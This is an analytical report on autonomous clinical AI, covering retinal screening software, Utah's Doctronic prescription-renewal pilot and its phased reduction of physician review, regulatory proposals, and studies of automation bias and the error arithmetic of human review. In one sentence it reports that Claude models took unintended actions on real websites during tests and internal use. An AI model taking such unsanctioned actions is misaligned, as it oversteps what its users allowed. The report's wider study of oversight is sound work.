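Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, often without early symptoms. To use IDx-DR, an assistant in a primary care clinic photographs both of the patient's eyes and uploads the pictures. If the software detects more than mild disease, it displays an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise it displays a recommendation to test again in 12 months. It gives no result if the picture quality is too poor.

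Michael Abràmoff and colleagues reported the decisive trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. A specialist centre then judged each patient's eyes from more detailed images. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of them (87%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%). Both figures exceeded the minimums the researchers had set before the trial.

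The software still missed about one in eight patients who needed a referral. The FDA could accept this partly because the disease usually progresses slowly and a patient it wrongly clears should be tested again in a year. The software doesn't treat anyone, and a patient it wrongly refers sees a specialist, who will probably notice the mistake.

The FDA limited the test to adults aged 22 and over who had not been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy. The agency advised against using it on pregnant patients or people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters. The software doesn't look for glaucoma or other eye diseases, so a patient who mistakes the test for a full eye examination could be worse off.

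The narrow task made autonomy much easier to justify. There was only one question, experts could establish the answer independently, and the researchers could test the software with the same kinds of patients and staff as in actual use. None of this is true of a chatbot that accepts any medical question.

### Later devices in Europe and the United States

The next American authorizations of this kind, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022, were for the same disease. In Europe, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification in 2022 for its radiology software, ChestLink. If ChestLink classifies a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence, it writes the final report and no radiologist has to read the image. It sends all other X-rays to a radiologist.

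ChestLink's makers made it safer by making it cautious about calling an X-ray normal. Louis Plesner and colleagues tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals for a 2023 study in *Radiology*. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays but cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones. If it had been used autonomously, radiologists would have had about 8% fewer X-rays to read. A hospital might reasonably decide that this saving is too small to justify the effort of using it.

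Software also treats patients without anyone approving each step. In 2023 the FDA cleared the iLet, an insulin pump system for type 1 diabetes. A clinician prescribes it, the user enters their body weight, and an algorithm then sets the insulin doses and adapts them to the user. In a 13-week trial of 326 people, average HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. The iLet makes far more treatment decisions than most systems called AI doctors. It also gets feedback within hours from a sensor that shows whether a dose was too high, while software that renews a blood pressure prescription may never receive data on what happened to the patient.

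### How Utah's prescription pilot works

In October 2025, Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors, signed a 12-month agreement with Utah that can be extended once. The state announced the pilot on January 6, 2026. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed even though it is titled a draft.

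The software can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness, laboratory tests and whether the drug is working.
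4. It applies clinical guidelines, and either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

A case goes to a physician automatically if there is a newer prescription with a different dose, if information conflicts, or if the case is clinically complex. Patients can ask for a human review at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

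The original list had 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, thyroid hormone and blood thinners. Some are odd choices for this kind of interview. Donepezil and memantine treat dementia, so the patient may not remember a side effect. The list also includes the painkiller ketorolac. The US label limits adults to five days on the tablets, but the shortest renewal is 30 days.

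The agreement reduces the physician's role in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What a physician reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before anything goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement sets the review threshold at the first 250 patients and does not mention drug classes. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a law firm's summary, instead describes it as the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The drug list has nine classes, so a separate threshold for each would have required about 2,250 reviewed cases. Under the agreement as written, Doctronic could reach 250 patients having treated hardly anyone on a blood thinner.

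The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the system must also show consistent safety before Phase 2 can start, so reaching 250 doesn't automatically end the first phase. The agreement lists what to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no minimum score.

### Whether a doctor is involved

The pilot's publicity suggested that the software was already working alone. In a January news release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce called it "autonomous AI" and said it would be the first to "legally prescribe routine refills". In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) still described a chatbot renewing prescriptions without a doctor.

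The state's later documents describe a more cautious arrangement, in which a licensed physician reviews and approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. The department said this in its April letter, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said the same after the pilot had run for about three months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in Phase 1 after seven months. A practitioner was reportedly still authorizing every request in November. The pilot was designed to become autonomous, but so far a doctor still has to approve each renewal, even though the patient doesn't have to visit one.

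Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in Phase 2, but the agreement requires a physician to review all of them afterwards. Utah's AI policy director can amend the review protocol in writing, but unless he does, the agreement is the more reliable source.

Even in Phase 3, each prescription could carry a clinician's name. The agreement protects clinicians from state discipline if they rely on the software and do nothing except serve as the named prescriber. A patient who saw a doctor's name on the bottle could easily assume the doctor had reviewed the case.

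### What the first results show

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

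The 97% agreement rate is generous. The second physician saw only the cases where the first had hesitated, so the second review could only raise the rate. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged the renewals on information that the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, they might not have known to ask about it. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

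Suppose 1,000 patients each request one renewal and these rates hold. The software recommends 720 renewals, and for about 22 of them neither physician is satisfied. It sends the other 280 requests to a physician, who considers about 87 of the referrals overly cautious. The 22 renewals wouldn't necessarily injure anyone, since most of these patients have taken the drug safely for months. According to the state's page, the reported disagreements carried at most "minor-to-moderate risk". But in Phase 3, most of those 22 renewals would go through without a physician seeing them.

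The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents when it published the page. This is limited evidence of safety, because physicians were checking every renewal before it took effect and the number of patients is small. If a system makes no serious errors in 250 cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. After 1,250 cases without a serious error, that limit falls to about 0.24%, or 24 serious errors in 10,000 renewals.

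Utah officials report in *Healthcare AI*, a set of undated slides for the state's medical board, that reviewers agree with the software about as often as they agree with each other. That is a fair standard for a judgment with no single right answer. But doctors who approve refills too readily would agree very often with each other and with software that does the same.

### The medical board's call to suspend the pilot

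Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter recommending its immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because the patient may have developed side effects, started an interacting drug or stopped benefiting. Without reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

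The department refused the next day, replying that a physician was already reviewing every refill and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This addressed the board's worry about the present but did little about the later phases, which the board had most reason to fear. Public Citizen raised that objection in May, warning that human review would become episodic.

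On May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded more fully in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which considers whether the software should need access to a patient's full medical record. The office points out that ordinary renewals often fall short of what the board described. Clinicians may approve them in a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. But the office also concedes that a patient's long-term record matters most in chronic disease, which is the pilot's sole focus.

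The office decided not to require patients to provide their records. It cited an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the pilot is supposed to help. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and note the reason if they decline both.

The memo considers the extra safety from compulsory records modest because the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This part of the reasoning is shaky, because the list includes blood thinners and chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and the memo later proposes laboratory checks for both. The list also includes thyroid hormone, which usually calls for regular blood tests.

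The board's intervention improved the pilot. The memo proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. The state's slides list one drug removed, better continuity of care and clearer liability terms. New proposals now go to a working group of the board for comment, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, still urged the board in a June letter to preserve physician oversight.

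In October, Utah approved three more pilots, for acne treatment, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, begins under physician review in three stages (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). It is a bigger step than automating renewals because the software writes the first prescription, before any clinician has decided that the drug suits the patient.

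### Placing the examples on a five-level scale

The word "autonomous" has been used for all of these products, which makes them hard to compare. Liu and Liu sort clinical AI by who authorizes an action in the individual case. One reading of their five levels gives these placements:

| Level | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | A program that displays a drug's label |
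| A1 | Advisory decision support | Software that ranks depression treatments for a psychiatrist |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Doctronic in Phase 1 |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | ChestLink; Doctronic in Phases 2 and 3 |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Arguably the iLet |

When a system moves from A2 to A3, a clinician no longer authorizes each case. Doctronic would make this move at the start of Phase 2. A physician would still review every renewal, but the patient might already have the pills by the time of the review. Phases 2 and 3 are therefore both at A3, although the amount of supervision differs greatly.

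IDx-DR shows why the scale applies to tasks rather than products. It issues a diagnostic result on its own, which looks like A3, but a positive result only advises a referral that someone at the clinic must arrange. A negative result has a greater practical effect, because the patient goes home and probably nobody looks at the photographs again.

A higher level doesn't necessarily mean more danger. An A1 system that advises on chemotherapy could do more harm than an A3 system that renews vitamin D prescriptions. Liu and Liu accept that a task may properly stay at A1 or A2, and they don't treat the top of the scale as a goal.

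### Proposals to let AI prescribe

Utah's approach fits awkwardly with federal law, which requires a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". A state can't waive federal law, and the Doctronic agreement expressly leaves it in force. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, but a later administration could reverse that position.

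The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert reintroduced in January 2025, would count an AI system as a practitioner if a state statute authorized it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or otherwise authorized it as a device. This has the advantage of requiring two independent bodies to agree, each within its own expertise, but the bill doesn't specify what evidence either should require. Once the FDA had authorized one prescribing system, similar ones might get clearance without a new clinical trial. A Senate draft on the same subject, the PATIENT AI Act, appeared in October 2026.

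The Cicero Institute's model law would have the states license AI instead. The best argument for this is that a licence allows ongoing oversight, since a regulator can attach conditions to it, investigate complaints and revoke it, whereas a waiver like Doctronic's expires just as the evidence is becoming useful. Under a related idea in Utah's slides, the FDA would evaluate an AI system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards. Like the FDA's own proposal to test competency, this would require predicting one ability from another, which is difficult. A licence limited to named tasks would avoid much of that difficulty.

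Medical organizations build their AI policies around the physician. The American Medical Association (AMA), which published a governance framework for AI in October 2026, has for years preferred the term "augmented intelligence", meaning software that supports doctors. Principles it adopted in 2023 call for specified points of human intervention, which should come earlier in a patient's care as the potential for harm rises. The strength of this position is that a doctor can notice signs a questionnaire doesn't cover, such as a patient's obvious weight loss since the spring. The position also allows some autonomy, and since 2021 the AMA's billing codes have included one for autonomous analysis of retinal images.

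The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, takes a similar position in guidance from April 2024. It says that a physician who uses AI remains responsible for the care and should be able to give a rationale for following the AI's advice. This is practical for a board, which can question and discipline a doctor but not a model. The guidance fits Phase 1 well, but it is hard to see how the named prescriber in Phase 3 could give a rationale for a renewal they never saw. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic nevertheless cites the federation's call for regulators and innovators to work together.

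### What would prove that review can end

These positions imply quite different standards of evidence.

| Position | What would justify ending case-by-case review |
|---|---|
| FDA, for IDx-DR | A trial in ordinary clinics that beats preset accuracy targets, judged by independent experts |
| Utah, for Doctronic | Consistent safety and agreement with physicians over at least 250 patients, with no published minimum score |
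| Healthy Technology Act | FDA authorization and a state statute |
| Cicero Institute | A state licence |
| AMA | No single test; the higher the potential for harm, the earlier a person must step in |
| Federation of State Medical Boards | No stated test; a physician stays responsible whatever the evidence |
| Liu and Liu | A safety case that ties each permission to evidence from the place of use |

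The first is the most convincing because it compares the software with the truth, or something close to it, while Utah compares it with doctors' opinions. A safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a specified use, could improve on Utah's approach. Liu and Liu would link it to a written scope of practice for the software and withdraw permissions when the conditions supporting them no longer hold. Doctronic might then be given autonomy for thyroid hormone years before blood thinners, or never be given it for blood thinners.

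The medical organizations are right that evidence about accuracy can't settle who should be responsible for a mistake. But an objection that no result could overcome isn't really about safety, and it would also have required a doctor to sign off on IDx-DR's results.

Utah could get better evidence fairly cheaply. Before Phase 2, actors could pose as patients with hidden problems, such as someone on a blood thinner who mentions black stools, a sign of bleeding, only in passing. The state could then randomly assign patients to physician review before or after the prescription is sent, and compare how soon they get their medicine, how many doses they miss and how often they are hospitalized. A trial of 1,000 patients would probably show whether the software saves time. It would be much too small to show whether removing the physician causes one extra serious bleed in every few thousand renewals,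 so the state would have to keep counting bleeds long after the pilot, even if the pilot seemed successful.

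## The argument that people catch the machine's errors

Utah's medical licensing board opposed the prescription pilot on the grounds that every refill needs a clinician's judgment. The most common argument for such case-by-case review is probably that a clinician will catch what the software misses. For it to justify a legal requirement, four things have to be true:

1. Clinical AI makes errors that could harm patients.
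2. A clinician can recognize those errors.
3. The clinician will recognize them under ordinary working conditions.
4. The errors that clinicians correct outweigh the good advice that they wrongly overrule.

Testing this argument requires comparing an AI's answers after human review with the same AI's answers without review. Most trials have instead compared doctors who have AI with doctors who don't, which measures how much the AI helps doctors. AI can make doctors much better at their work even if their review makes its answers slightly worse.

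### How often clinical AI is wrong

Clinical AI demonstrably makes errors. In 2025 researchers ran a trial at 16 clinics of Penda Health, a private network in Kenya, where GPT-4o read the clinician's notes during each visit and warned of possible mistakes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that experts examined 1,000 outputs behind the most serious warnings and judged 42 unsafe or inappropriate. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that searches medical texts before a language model answers. Even with GPT-5, CORA wrongly answered about one in five open-ended dermatology questions drawn from case reports published after the model was trained.

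Newer models make fewer mistakes, but nobody has eliminated them. Errors can also be actions, not just wrong answers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use.

### Which errors a clinician can recognize

People are fairly good at finding errors when someone asks them to look. In an experiment in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, researchers put common mistakes into 200 radiology reports, such as writing "left" for "right" or leaving out a finding. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%. Checking notes produced by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes. The review also warns that omissions are harder to catch.

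A doctor is also unlikely to catch an error they would have made themselves. An experiment by Chanda and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often this happens. They asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and its sources. This version of CORA used a weaker model, Llama-4 Scout. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In almost half of those (44), the doctor had also been wrong before seeing CORA's answer, and so was poorly placed to notice the error.

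In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of the same program and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance, apparently because some inputs were harder. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) applies the idea to doctors and language models. In its hypothetical example, a hospital checks 1,000 cases and finds that only the clinician is wrong on 80, only the model on 60, and both on 15. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 7, so the hospital would overestimate its safety if it multiplied the two error rates together.

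The evidence from breast screening is more encouraging. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either the software or the human readers had missed, but not both. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers the software missed and 21 mm for those the people missed, so the software and the people seem to have different weaknesses. Because the researchers picked cases where the readers disagreed, the study doesn't show how often both miss the same cancer.

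### What clinicians do with wrong advice

An ability to recognize errors isn't much use if the clinician stops looking for them. The best-known experiment on automation bias is by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, from 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

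| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right once the software had misled them.

Newer experiments with language models have found a smaller but still worrying effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately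 put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The average score was 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Since only half the cases contained errors, the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large. The scores differed this much even though only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

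Other results vary widely. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a small study, mostly of nurses, in which participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied on AI very little. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. The people, the task and the quality of the advice all seem to matter, so there is no single rate of automation bias that a regulator could use in a rule.

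Chanda and colleagues' most interesting finding concerns sources. In 48 decisions the doctor had started with the right answer and CORA then displayed a wrong one. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these. But the result depended heavily on whether they thought a cited source supported CORA:

| | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
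| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random. A doctor who already found the answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously. Still, the sources helped the doctors accept good advice and, it seems, bad advice too, which should bother anyone who relies on the FDA's exemption for software that shows clinicians the basis of its advice.

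None of these experiments reproduces an ordinary clinic. Participants had no patients waiting, and the deliberate errors were far more common than a hospital would tolerate in a real product. The experiments are good evidence that clinicians often follow wrong advice, but they can't show how many patients this harms.

### Good advice wrongly overruled

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, gets most of the attention and is the only cognitive bias that the EU's AI Act names. Clinicians also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice from software. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the Act could encourage companies to design products that make people too suspicious, since a company worried about automation bias can protect itself by casting doubt on its own software's output. Staff would then reject good advice, which would harm the hospital and its patients.

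Clinicians in the Penda trial often disregarded good advice, at least in part. Experts considered 918 of the 1,000 outputs behind serious warnings to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged 716 of these decisions unjustified. Most of those must have been failures to follow sound advice in full, because the experts had rated only 82 outputs less favorably. The clinicians may sometimes have had good reasons that were not recorded, such as what a patient could afford.

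This may be part of the reason the trial's main result was disappointing. An earlier study in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), estimated that the tool would avert diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, published that study jointly with Penda, according to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. The later trial randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool but wasn't statistically significant. The tool did improve clinicians' notes and treatment plans, but those improvements may not make many more patients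 healthier, at least within two weeks.

In a Swedish breast-screening trial of 54,991 women, radiologists met to decide whom to call back for more tests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled 14.2% of the women whom a single radiologist had flagged, but only 4.6% of those whom only the software had flagged. Of the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged by a single radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged only by the software. Some of this gap is due to selection, because the radiologists presumably recalled only the most convincing of the software's cases. But they clearly gave more weight to a colleague's flags than to the software's, and the cancer figures don't suggest that the colleague's flags were more reliable.

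*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed German radiologists who could use AI on about 261,000 examinations. The software labelled easy-looking examinations as normal and warned radiologists when they were about to pass one it had rated highly suspicious.

| What the radiologists did | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
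| Investigated further although the software had labelled the examination normal | 1,905 | 20 |
| Accepted the software's warning | 541 | 204 |

The radiologists caught 20 cancers that the software would have missed, but about 94 other women were recalled for each one. Radiologists also accepted fewer than half of the 2,233 warnings they saw. A smaller experiment, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, recorded 45 cancers that the second reader missed. In 13 of these cases, the AI had correctly flagged the cancer and the second reader dismissed the flag. It made almost no difference whether the reader knew that the flag came from AI.

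### Do doctors improve on the AI's answers?

Two studies in 2024 made many researchers doubt that humans and AI systems naturally work well together. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases. Access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve performance when the person was better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better.

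Later research has shown that design can help doctors a lot, but not that doctors add much to the AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 American physicians on the cases from the 2024 trial, using a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the physician's.

| Who diagnosed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
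| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The differences between the bottom three rows are small enough to be due to chance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed ten studies and found that doctors with language models didn't consistently do better than the models alone. They rightly call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain, because most of their estimates are based on only two or three studies.

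These comparisons favour the AI in one respect, because someone had already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them down, which is a large part of a doctor's work. A reviewer who can examine the patient again can get information that isn't in the written case.

### When review lowers total errors

The CT example compared two radiologists checking the same software. To see how the result changes with the software's accuracy, let *e* be the share of outputs that the AI gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the clinician corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overrules. Without review, the error rate is *e*. With review it is:

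*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

So review lowers the total only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, which means the clinician must fix more errors than they introduce.

Suppose a doctor reviews 10,000 recommendations, corrects 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers. Most of the experiments above suggest that reviewers would do worse than this.

| AI error rate | Errors without review | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors with review |
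|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 180 | 580 |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| 2% | 200 | 120 | 196 | 276 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 198 | 238 |

The doctor is equally skilled in every row, but review nearly halves the worst system's errors and more than doubles the best system's. Review reduces errors only when the AI's error rate is above about 3.2%.

Like the CT example, this calculation treats every error as equally bad. If an uncorrected AI error does ten times as much harm as wrongly overruling a correct answer, review by the same doctor is worthwhile as long as the AI is wrong in more than about 1 in 300 cases. The difference in harm might be that large for blood thinners, where an AI error could cause a bleed and an unnecessary override only delays a refill. It wouldn't be for a sepsis alarm, because rejecting a correct alarm can be fatal. A legislature that wants to require review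 therefore needs some idea of which mistake is worse for each task.

Chanda and colleagues' counts allow the same calculation with real doctors. CORA gave 92 wrong answers. The doctors avoided 31 of those errors, but they gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, mostly because they kept their own answer. That makes 128 errors in total, 36 more than if they had accepted every answer CORA displayed. At those rates of correction and overruling, CORA would have had to be wrong about 24% of the time for review to prevent as many errors as it added.

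On this test, the doctors' review of CORA's answers, which the argument depends on, made the results worse, even though the doctors rejected nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers in cases they had got right themselves. This doesn't show that the doctors were useless or that CORA should replace them. The doctors made 215 errors working alone, so the software helped them greatly. The questions were multiple-choice, a format that suits a language model better than it suits medicine.

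### Why better AI is harder to supervise

Doctors probably become less alert as the AI improves, but the table assumes that their alertness stays constant. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a doctor reviews 50 cases a day, an error will appear about once every 20 working days, among 1,000 outputs that look much the same.

In 2013 Karla Evans and colleagues measured how much more often radiologists miss cancers when cancers are rare. They added 50 mammograms with cancer to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed only 12%. The study did not test software errors, but there is no obvious reason why rare software errors should be easier to notice than rare cancers.

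Deferring to the AI can be a sensible response to experience as well as a result of inattention. In the table, about 77% of the doctor's overrides are right when the AI's error rate is 10%, but only about 23% are right when it is 1%. A doctor who finds out how the cases ended will learn to overrule the AI less often, and will learn faster if they expect a jury to blame them for rejecting correct advice. If the doctor then corrects half as many errors and introduces half as many, review does less harm but also less good. Eventually the doctor approves nearly everything, so the review changes little but still costs money.

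Clinicians' skills can also fade after they start using AI. The strongest evidence comes from four centres in Poland that introduced AI to highlight polyps during colonoscopy. The Decoder reports that Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI, some before the centres introduced the software and some after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The true drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to the figures in HMP Global Learning Network's summary.

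This study of one AI system was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods. It also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2025), endoscopists detected significantly more adenomas while using AI. A hospital that always has the software running might accept some loss of unaided skill, but the case for human review relies on that skill. If using the AI gradually erodes doctors' ability to find polyps alone, they become a worse check on it while everyone comes to trust it more.

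### Ways to improve review

The simplest proposal is for clinicians to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Amoei and colleagues recommend this for every case, with an independent second clinician deciding when the first clinician and the AI disagree. The evidence for this approach is mixed. In Chanda and colleagues' study, all the doctors answered first, but they still changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA misled them. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first, presumably because the analysis was usually good.

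The order can affect the AI too. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to disregard the physician's opinion. It still listed all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases when it received that opinion with the case, compared with 3% when it analysed the case without it. A hospital that wants two independent opinions therefore has to keep the doctor's answer out of the model's input and hide the model's answer from the doctor. The greatest benefit of an independent first reading may be that it leaves a record, which lets the hospital estimate how many errors its clinicians correct and how many they introduce.

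Selective referral, in which the hospital uses the AI to decide which cases need more human attention, has much better evidence. MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, tested this in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

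Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

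The first row matters most, because a cancer that appears between screenings may be one that the readers missed. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, and it did. The result doesn't establish that AI-supported screening was better, because the difference could be due to chance. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

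MASAI is the best evidence so far that a hospital can safely reduce human review, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial therefore supports using one radiologist instead of two in most cases, but provides no direct evidence about using none. It also tested the referral rule and the marks on the images together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Another approach is to tell the reviewer where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The result is promising, especially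 since 20 hours of training hadn't prevented a large drop in the earlier group. But the method shifts some of the trust from one model to three others, and doctors might be less careful with a wrong answer if it gets a green light than if they see no light.

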